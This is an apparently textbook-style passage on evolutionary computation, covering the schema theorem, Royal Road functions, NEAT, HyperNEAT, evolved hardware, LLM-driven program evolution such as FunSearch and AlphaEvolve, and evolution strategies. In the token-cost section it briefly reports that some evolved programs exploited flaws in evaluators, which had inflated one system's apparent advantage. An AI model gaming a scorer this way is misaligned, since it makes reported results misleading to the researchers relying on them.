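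Holland's schema theorem concerns how many copies of a schema to expect in the next generation. In the version that White gives, which includes the effects of mutation, the theorem is:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H, t)/f̄(t) · (1 − p_c · d(H)/(ℓ − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o(H)

- m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match schema H.
- f(H, t) is the average score of those strings, and f̄(t) is the average score of the whole population.
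- p_c is the probability of crossover, and p_m is the probability that mutation changes a given bit.
- d(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed bits, o(H) is the number of fixed bits, and ℓ is the length of the string.

The first fraction is the effect of selection when a string's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score. The two brackets are the chances that crossover and mutation leave the schema intact. In strings of 64 bits, with p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.005, a block of eight adjacent fixed bits keeps at least 89 percent of the copies expected from selection. The theorem therefore guarantees that the block's expected number of copies will grow if the strings containing it have an average score at least 1.13 times the population's. If the eight bits are spread from one end of the string to the other, the required ratio rises to 3.5, so the order of the parts in a genotype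 can matter.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the building-block hypothesis. It gives a lower bound for only one generation ahead, and it accounts for crossover only as a way of destroying schemata. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, argues that it has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs, because such conclusions relied on an unstated assumption that the scores of parents and offspring are correlated. An exact version of the theorem, in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (2000), shows fit schemata forming from fit parts, but no general preference for short schemata with few fixed bits.

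Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the hypothesis on problems designed for it. Their Royal Road functions use 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight bits. In the simplest, R1, each block made up entirely of 1s adds 8 points, and an incomplete block adds nothing. The 1992 version also gave bonuses for adjacent pairs of complete blocks, for each complete half and for the complete string. A genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string of this version with crossover, and 1,022 without it.

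The researchers then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but the average fell to 427 generations. With the bonuses in place, a string that completed a pair of blocks gained so much that its descendants soon took over the population, carrying whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. This effect, which Mitchell and colleagues call hitchhiking, often wiped out complete blocks that other strings had already found. In Avida, by contrast, EQ had never evolved without rewards for simpler functions. Intermediate rewards can therefore help or hurt, depending in part on whether the population can keep its other partial solutions.

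A bigger surprise came when they compared the genetic algorithm with hill-climbing. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing*, report these averages over 200 runs on R1:

| Method | Evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill-climbers that accept only improvements (two versions) | Not found in 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill-climber | 6,179 |

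The random-mutation hill-climber holds one string, flips one random bit and keeps the result if the score is no lower. It needed about a tenth of the genetic algorithm's evaluations, on a problem designed to suit the genetic algorithm. It differs from the two failed hill-climbers mainly in accepting equal scores. This is decisive on R1 because a block with seven 1s scores no more than a block with none, so a search that requires every flip to raise the score gets stuck almost at once.

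These results refuted the expectation that a genetic algorithm will beat simple hill-climbing whenever a problem consists of building blocks. Crossover was still useful, since it nearly halved the time in the 1992 experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also calculated the speed of an ideal genetic algorithm, one that recognises every complete block, keeps it and immediately combines it with the others. For N blocks of K bits, the ideal algorithm needs about 2^K(ln N + 0.58) evaluations, or roughly 700 on R1, and the hill-climber needs about N times as many. Nobody can use the ideal algorithm, because it requires knowing the blocks in advance, but its speed shows how much there is to gain.

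To get closer to it, a real genetic algorithm needs a large population and weak selection, so that hitchhiking doesn't wipe out variety, but selection must also be strong enough to preserve the blocks it finds. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, point out that some of these requirements conflict. On a 128-bit function called R4, where each new level of combination added only a little to the score, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill-climber, and much faster. Neither reached the fourth. Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, found that researchers had offered several different explanations for the failure on R1, so hitchhiking may not be the whole story. (Mathematicians have since proved that crossover speeds up the search on certain problems.)

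### Growing networks with NEAT

Crossover is particularly difficult with neural networks. Two networks may contain the same three hidden neurons in different orders, ABC and CBA. If crossover combines the first neuron of ABC with the last two of CBA, it produces ABA, which has lost C. The problem is worse when the parents have different numbers of neurons. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen addressed it with NEAT, a method they introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002).

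NEAT starts with networks that connect inputs directly to outputs, with no hidden neurons. Mutation can change weights, add a connection between two existing neurons, or insert a new neuron into an existing connection. To insert a neuron, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the new neuron has weight 1 and the one out of it has the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

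Each new connection gets the next free innovation number, which it keeps in all its descendants. If the same change happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Here are three networks with inputs a and b, an output o, and hidden neurons h and k:

| Innovation number | Connection | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to o | off | off | on |
| 2 | b to o | on | on | off |
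| 3 | a to h | on | on | |
| 4 | h to o | on | on | |
| 5 | b to h | | on | |
| 6 | b to k | | | on |
| 7 | k to o | | | on |

When networks 1 and 2 cross over, NEAT lines up their connections by number. Both parents have connections 1 to 4, so the child gets each of those weights from one parent at random. Connection 5 exists only in network 2, and the child inherits it if network 2 has the better score. Because the numbers record where each connection came from, NEAT can match connections without analyzing what each neuron does.

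The same numbers measure how different two networks are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

D counts the unmatched connections whose numbers fall within the other network's range, and E counts those beyond it. W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching connections, and N is the number of connections in the larger network, though Stanley and Miikkulainen set N to 1 for small networks. With their usual settings (c₁ = c₂ = 1, c₃ = 0.4), networks 1 and 2 differ by 1 plus a term for the weights, and networks 1 and 3 by at least 4. They placed networks that differed by less than 3 in the same species.

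A network's score is divided by the size of its species, and networks compete mostly within their species. A new neuron often lowers a network's score until mutation has adjusted the neuron's weights, and without this speciation, selection would usually remove the larger network before then.

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed one part of NEAT at a time and tested the result on a simulated cart that has to balance two poles of different lengths:

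| Version | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| Without crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Starting from random structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Without speciation | 25,600 | 25% |
| Without growth | 30,239 | 80% |

Every part helped, but crossover, which innovation numbers were invented to make possible, helped least. Starting small and protecting new structures helped much more.

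### CPPNs and HyperNEAT

NEAT still stores every connection separately, which becomes impractical for networks with millions of them. In 2007 Stanley proposed compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value. Its neurons compute different functions, which create regularities. A bell-shaped function of x gives a pattern symmetrical about the middle, and a sine wave gives one that repeats. Combining them can produce repetition with variation, like the fingers of a hand.

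HyperNEAT uses CPPNs to build larger neural networks. The designer gives each neuron in the large network a position, for instance on a grid. For every pair of neurons, the program feeds both positions, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), into the CPPN, and the output becomes the weight of the connection between them. If the output is close to zero, the program leaves the connection out. NEAT evolves the CPPNs, and each one is scored by how well the large network it builds performs.

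Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, tested this on images that contain a small box and a large one. The network had to mark the centre of the large box. The task is very regular, since the same comparison has to work everywhere in the image. The researchers evolved CPPNs for images of 11 by 11 pixels and used them to generate networks for images of up to 55 by 55. The largest had over eight million connections, and the networks worked without further evolution.

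HyperNEAT does less well when there is no pattern to exploit. In *How a Generative Encoding Fares as Problem-Regularity Decreases* (2008), Jeff Clune, Charles Ofria and Robert Pennock used a task where each output has to copy one particular input, and varied how regularly inputs were paired with outputs. HyperNEAT beat a direct encoding when the pairing was regular. Its advantage shrank as the pairing became more random, and on the most irregular versions it did worse than the direct encoding.

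Clune and colleagues later combined the two, using HyperNEAT to find the overall pattern and then switching to a direct encoding to adjust individual weights. This improved performance by up to 40 percent on some problems. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT* (2013), Thomas van den Berg and Shimon Whiteson showed that CPPNs with at most one hidden neuron could solve several of the standard test problems, and that HyperNEAT failed on harder variants that required more complex patterns. Its early successes may therefore owe much to how simple the patterns in those problems were.

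### How modular structure arises

A system is modular if its parts form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. Engineers design modular systems so that they can change one module without disturbing the rest. Evolution on a fixed goal often produces designs that are not modular, because a score that depends only on outputs does not reward modularity.

Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, evolved networks to report whether a certain kind of pattern was present on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input, with four pixels on each side. In one set of runs, selection was based only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with lower connection costs, as a second objective. The networks evolved with both objectives were significantly more modular and performed slightly better.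 In 56 percent of those runs, the final network processed the left and right sides in separate modules, which never happened in the performance-only runs. The modular networks also adapted faster when the researchers changed the goal.

The likely reason is that the two sides can do most of their computation independently, so connections between them add to the connection cost and bring little benefit. Jung had seen something similar in 2007 with a different encoding, when a small penalty for size in the score was enough to produce modular networks on problems made of several independent parts. Both experiments used tasks that split naturally, and a connection cost can't be expected to produce modules on a task that doesn't.

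Changing goals can also be enough to produce modularity. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved circuits of NAND gates and switched the goal every 20 generations. Both goals required the XOR of each of two pairs of inputs, but one combined the results with AND and the other with OR. The population evolved circuits with a separate module for each XOR, and could adapt to a switch by rewiring the part that combined their results. With a fixed goal, the circuits were usually not modular. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* reports that modules also arise when neighbouring populations have different goals made of the same subgoals and some populations occasionally die out. Migrants then recolonise the empty places, and crossover helps them adapt quickly by recombining modules from different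 populations. This recombination is close to what the building-block hypothesis describes, except that the modules had to evolve first.

### An analogue filter and the ST5 antenna

In *Automated Synthesis of Analog Electrical Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (1997), John Koza, Forrest Bennett and colleagues encoded each circuit as a program tree that grows it from a simple "embryo" circuit with a power source, a load and some wires. The program's instructions turn wires into resistors, capacitors or coils, and add new wires in series or in parallel. Crossover swaps parts of two programs, and the resulting programs still build circuits.

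One goal was a low-pass filter, which lets through frequencies below 1,000 hertz and blocks those above 2,000. A simulator computed each circuit's output voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 to 100,000 hertz. The score added up the differences from the ideal voltage, with ten times the weight wherever the output was outside the allowed range, and left out frequencies between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz. In a run with a population of 320,000, a circuit that met the specification at every tested frequency appeared in generation 49, after about 16 million simulations. Its total error was 0.0078 volts. The circuit was a ladder of coils and capacitors of the kind George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917, although the score had no term that favored ladders. These figures come from simulation, where components have exactly the values the program assigns to them.

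Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden used two encodings to evolve a spacecraft antenna, as they describe in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011). One was a list of numbers, and the other was a tree of instructions, such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle", for drawing a wire that could branch. Each genotype described one arm, and the program copied it four times around the centre. A simulator calculated the antenna's signal strength in different directions and how much power it reflected back at its two operating frequencies, and the score combined these.

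The team built the best designs and tested them against an antenna that a contractor had designed by hand. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Al Globus and colleagues, 2006) reports that, on a mock-up of the spacecraft, which carries two antennas, two conventional antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency and two evolved ones 93 percent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one about five months.

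NASA then changed the planned orbit, so the antenna also had to send a signal straight along its axis. An antenna with four identical arms can't do this well, because the arms' contributions cancel out in that direction. The team changed the score to reflect the new requirement, and changed the encoding so that a genotype described a single arm with no copies. They had new designs in less than a month, and the three spacecraft that launched on 22 March 2006 used one of them.

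## Language models as the source of new candidates

With the encodings described so far, random changes still produce valid candidates. Ordinary source code is easier to break. For example, swapping two random pieces of a Python file usually produces a file that doesn't run. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from huge amounts of human-written code, can change a program so that it usually still runs and sometimes works better. Researchers can therefore use LLMs to evolve code in everyday programming languages.

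With classical mutation and crossover, only selection directs the search. A language model can also direct it, because the task description and earlier programs it is given both influence what it writes. Some of the progress may therefore come from the model's knowledge rather than from selection, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much.

### The FunSearch loop

The user of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind developed, supplies an evaluator, a program skeleton and a first version of the function to evolve. The first version can be trivial, such as one that always returns 0. FunSearch keeps its programs in an archive made up of separate populations called islands, and repeats these steps:

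1. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both functions into a prompt, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of increasing score, and adds the opening line of a version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new function on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score.
5. FunSearch adds the function to the archive, unless it crashed, ran out of time or memory, or produced an invalid result.

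Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that more than two added little. They think the model can pick up patterns that the programs share. This makes prompting with two programs a loose kind of crossover, although the model doesn't have to use code from either parent.

FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Islands limit the hitchhiking seen in the Royal Road experiments, because a successful program can spread to other islands only at a restart.

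The language model does not change during a run. The researchers used Codey, a fast model for writing code, and generated about a million programs with it to get their results. They describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and doubt that it uses much context about the problem.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 members, and FunSearch found one with 512. For n from 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes.

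The researchers also used FunSearch to study how fast the largest cap set grows with n. Mathematicians measure this growth with a number called the capacity, which they knew to be between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They then restricted the search to constructions with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases feasible, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the bound is still far below the upper one.

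FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a rule has to choose a bin for each. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03 percent more. Many of the evolved rules chose the fullest bin only if the item fitted very tightly, and otherwise chose a bin with more room, leaving a larger space that a later item could use.

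### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe FunSearch's successor, also from Google DeepMind. They list these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Programs drawn from the model | Millions | Thousands |
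| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Scores per program | One | One or several |

AlphaEvolve's prompt contains the program to improve, several earlier programs with their scores, and instructions. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers. The model usually replies with an edit instead of a full program. It quotes a passage of the current code exactly and gives the text that should replace it. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator tests the result. In an example with an image classifier, the model proposed increasing the number of processing blocks from three to six and switching to a training method that penalises large weights.

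Evaluation can happen in stages, with quick tests first and tests that need more computation only for candidates that do well. The archive combines islands with a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best program of each kind. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when they cared about only one. They suggest this is because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. Lexicase selection benefits from specialists for a similar reason.

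AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve led to a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. According to Novikov and colleagues, it is the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work recursively on larger matrices. They report improvements for 14 matrix sizes.

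AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods. The researchers gave it a standard search based on gradient descent, and it rewrote parts of that search, including the starting values, the error measure and the training method. For each version, the evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications found and the share of random starts that reached that number. The share let selection distinguish between programs with the same best result. The successful program resulted from 15 mutations.

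### Programs that build and programs that search

The cap set program builds its object directly. Searching over such programs favours objects with a simple structure, and a counting argument helps explain why. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a graph with 50 points and as many connections as possible, but no closed loops of three or four connections. Fifty points have 1,225 possible connections, so there are 2^1225 graphs. Fewer than 2^1000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in 10^67 of the graphs.

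A search that adds and removes single connections can get stuck at any of a huge number of irregular local optima. Short programs can generate almost none of these graphs. The best graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular and has a short description. Many different programs can generate it, which makes it even easier to find.

FunSearch strengthens this bias by selecting shorter programs more often as parents, and language models tend to write code that resembles human code. The final construction in the capacity work has 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. The bias helps only when a good solution has a short description. Romera-Paredes and colleagues hypothesize that this is true of most problems people care about.

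Direct construction is also slow, because an ordinary search can test a great many graphs in the time a language model takes to write one program. AlphaEvolve's search mode makes up for this by making each candidate a search method. One call to the model can produce a method that tests millions of constructions within its 100-second time limit.

In this mode the bias towards simplicity applies to the search method, so the object it finds can be irregular. This helps when the best solution has no neat pattern, but readers can usually learn little about the solution from the program. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build a solution directly work better when the solution is highly symmetric, and that programs that search for one work better otherwise.

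### AlphaEvolve's record

Novikov and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and improved on it on about 20 percent. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering the best known bound in Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In a packing problem, it reduced the side of the smallest known hexagon that could hold a given number of smaller ones from 4.000 to 3.942. These results are strong evidence of what AlphaEvolve can find, because anyone can check a construction without trusting the system that produced it. The percentages are weaker evidence of how it would do on other problems, since the researchers chose which ones to test.

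In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, aiming to report every problem they tried, including failures and brief attempts. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In others it fell short of published results, and it never found an arrangement of eight touching cylinders. The researchers say it sometimes struggles when scores don't rise gradually as candidates get closer to a solution. They recommend it for problems that current mathematics could solve but where nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

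One of their successes involved Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a space with finitely many points. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found constructions slightly smaller than the best known ones. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof for one of them, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned this into a proof that a computer can check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction was close to one in a published paper, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

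Setting up a problem took the researchers up to a few hours on average. On one fairly easy problem, runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. On a harder problem, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. Using both kinds of model sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because the cheap model added variety.

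A few hours may be typical only for well-defined mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

Most of the evidence from industry comes from Google and its customers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post published in May, makes these claims:

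- AlphaEvolve proposed an unusual circuit design that went into Google's next generation of TPUs, its chips for machine learning.
- It helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a feasible solution to a power-grid problem from 14 percent to over 88 percent.
- It cut "write amplification" in the database system Spanner by 20 percent. This is the amount of data written to storage relative to the amount requested.

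Of the three results, the circuit provides the best evidence that engineers trusted the output, since a mistake in a chip is expensive. The post does not describe the tests behind these figures or compare AlphaEvolve with other methods given the same effort. A feasible solution for the power grid satisfies the constraints but may still be an expensive way to run it.

In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects testimonials from companies and research groups. The payments company Klarna said it had doubled the speed of a training pipeline after three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidates. The retailer Coolblue reported reducing the error of its demand forecasts by over 5 percent in about 200 iterations. Old Dominion University said AlphaEvolve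 had rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The prompt may not have included that literature, but the formula was probably in the language model's training data. The testimonials show that the method is useful outside mathematics, but they leave out customers for whom it failed.

Other groups have had similar success without Google's AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that the general approach matters more than the details of AlphaEvolve, though the two systems didn't have equal budgets in the comparison.

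### A hint in the prompt

An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how much can depend on information that isn't part of the score. The problem is set in the plane of all q² pairs of elements from a number system with q elements. A Nikodym set is a set of points in this plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The goal is to make the set as small as possible.

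When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. The researchers first ran AlphaEvolve without mentioning this, and its sets left out only on the order of q log q points. When they ran it again and told it that a set of the known size was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later several that matched the known bound up to smaller terms. For q = 101², the plane has about 104 million points, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000.

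The hint changed only what the model wrote, not the evaluator or any candidate's score. A hint could not have affected random mutation in this way. Georgiev and colleagues call the effect curious and do not explain it. The formula may have led the model towards constructions that rely on q being a square, because q^(3/2) is a whole number only in that case. Georgiev and colleagues describe only one experiment with the hint and one without, so chance may also have played a part.

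The hint was a bound that mathematicians had already proved. On an open problem, a researcher could only guess what is possible. The experiment also makes it harder to judge claims of rediscovery, because a little knowledge in the prompt can determine whether a system finds a known result.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a similar effect with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. The task was to pack 26 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt gives the best known sum and several pieces of expert advice. All three runs with this prompt reached the sum that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, but only one of three did with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Three runs of each are too few for a firm conclusion, but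 they show why two systems should be compared using the same prompt.

### Comparing evolution with repeated sampling

If the model and the prompt contribute so much, a simpler method might do just as well. The simplest is independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs from the task description alone and the evaluator picks the best. Gideoni and colleagues compared this with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They also tried sequential sampling, in which the model writes programs in batches and each new batch draws on a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. Sequential sampling builds on earlier programs but doesn't favour the better ones, because the evaluator's scores are used only at the end to pick the winner.

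Each method had $20 per problem for model fees, and all used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Here are six of the nine results:

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
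| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling would be hopeless with random mutations, but it can work here because a language model's changes to a program are often improvements.

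Independent sampling is also stronger than it sounds, because a sampled program can run its own search, trying many constructions and returning the best. Much of the selection then happens inside the program, as it does in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people formulated the problem mattered more than which method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

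Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could have changed several of the comparisons. The budget was also small, at $20 per experiment, and no experiment came close to AlphaEvolve's result of 593 on the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one. They expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each, in which a very simple pipeline competed well with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

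They also found that independent sampling did poorly in one case, a set of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. It matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, in only two of the ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. Building on earlier programs seems to have helped here even without selection by score.

### More runs or longer runs

In *Evolution or Illusion* (September 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured how unreliable a comparison based on a single run can be. They ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, and used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs of any length.

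The ranking of the systems changed with the number of runs. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve had the best expected score after one run, 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. For the best of 40 runs, EvoX was ahead, 0.0352 to 0.0350. A system whose results vary widely can do worse on average and still produce the best program over many runs.

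The best way to divide a budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to servers that run language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations when given a tenth of the full budget, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division without trying many.

### Comparing at equal cost

Most comparisons with independent sampling give both methods the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues pointed out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026) that this favours evolution. Tokens are the units of text that language-model providers charge for. An independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, while a program from an evolutionary system used about 16,000 to 39,000, because its prompt must include the current program and part of the archive. The average ratio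 was 5.7.

The researchers replayed the logs of 600 evolutionary runs and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. They also removed programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators. The table shows the percentage by which evolution's best score exceeded that of sampling, with the range across the three systems:

| Task | Equal number of programs, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, another model |
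|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31 to 33 | 23 to 28 | 17 to 26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 7 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 2 to 6 | −1 to 5 | 53 to 59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 15 to 25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 0 | 0 | 6 to 15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28 percent. Counting tokens reduced the average advantage only modestly, from about 9 percent to 7, although, according to the paper's abstract, the advantage of evolutionary systems is often an accounting artifact. The biggest correction came from removing an exploit that had made one system look five times as good as sampling on transaction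 scheduling.

Oved and colleagues say their margins are lower bounds. The comparison had to stop at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, when the independent samples ran out, so it used only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, while the last doubling of the number of samples had improved the sampling score by 0 to 3.6 percent, depending on the task. Evolution's lead would probably grow with larger budgets.

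A small percentage can also be a large difference in practice. AlphaEvolve improved the best known circle packing from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gain of less than 0.07 percent, so evolution's 4 percent advantage with GPT-5 mini is the difference between an ordinary packing and one close to the record. In the $20 experiments, which used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro for sampling, independent sampling came within about 0.2 percent of ShinkaEvolve on the same kind of problem. The value of evolution therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the task. The last column of the table supports this, since the margins for Gemini 2.5 Flash were much larger than those for GPT-5 mini on the same three tasks.

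### Long paths of small improvements

Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to the number of steps it takes to reach a good solution. On that problem, further edits to a good program kept improving it, while on the other tasks a program written from scratch was almost as good and cost much less.

A simplified calculation shows why the length of the path matters. Suppose a good program needs m separate improvements, and the model gets each one right with probability p. An independent sample has to get all of them right at once, which takes 1/p^m attempts on average. Evolution can find one improvement, keep it and look for the next, which takes m/p attempts. If each of those attempts costs as much as six independent samples and p is 0.1, the average costs are:

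| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Evolution (in units of one sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 300 |

Sampling takes less compute than evolution for one or two improvements, but far more for five. With a better model, sampling keeps its advantage for more improvements, up to six if p is 0.5. This may partly explain why the margins differed so much between models, though Oved and colleagues did not test it.

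The calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score, so that selection can keep it, and that no early choice blocks a later one. If the score rises only when all m improvements are in place, evolution loses its advantage, and its longer prompts still take more compute. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program seems to have benefited from a long series of 15 mutations, although some of them may not have been necessary.

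*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides further evidence in favour of evolution. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. They compared repeated prompting with evolution from scratch and evolution that started from existing programs, running each version ten times and producing 64 programs per run. All forms of evolution kept improving as they produced more programs, while prompting alone gained little after its first few attempts. The comparison matched the methods by number of programs rather than by tokens. If the cost ratio that Oved and colleagues measured also applied here, prompting could have had about 365 attempts for the same money, but its early plateau suggests the extra attempts would have helped only a little.

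## Evolving the weights of large neural networks

In program evolution, a language model writes the candidates while its weights stay the same. Researchers can also evolve those weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each artificial neuron affects others. NEAT changed both a network's structure and its weights, but with large models the search usually changes only the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and until recently most researchers thought that was too many for a method that gets one number from each test.

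### The estimator

The usual method is a modern form of evolution strategy (ES). It keeps a single network, with weights θ, and repeats these steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise to every weight. Copy i has the weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Score each copy.
3. Multiply each ε_i by the score of its copy, and average the results.
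4. Move θ a small distance in the direction of this average.

The average estimates a gradient, although nobody has computed a derivative. Let F(θ) be the score and J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] the average score of the noisy copies. If x = θ + σε stands for the weights of a copy, x has a normal density p(x) proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²), and

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

On the right-hand side, only p depends on θ, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(x)(x − θ)/σ². Since (x − θ)/σ² = ε/σ,

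∇J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) (x − θ)/σ² dx = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

F itself can have jumps or flat stretches, because averaging over the noise makes J smooth.

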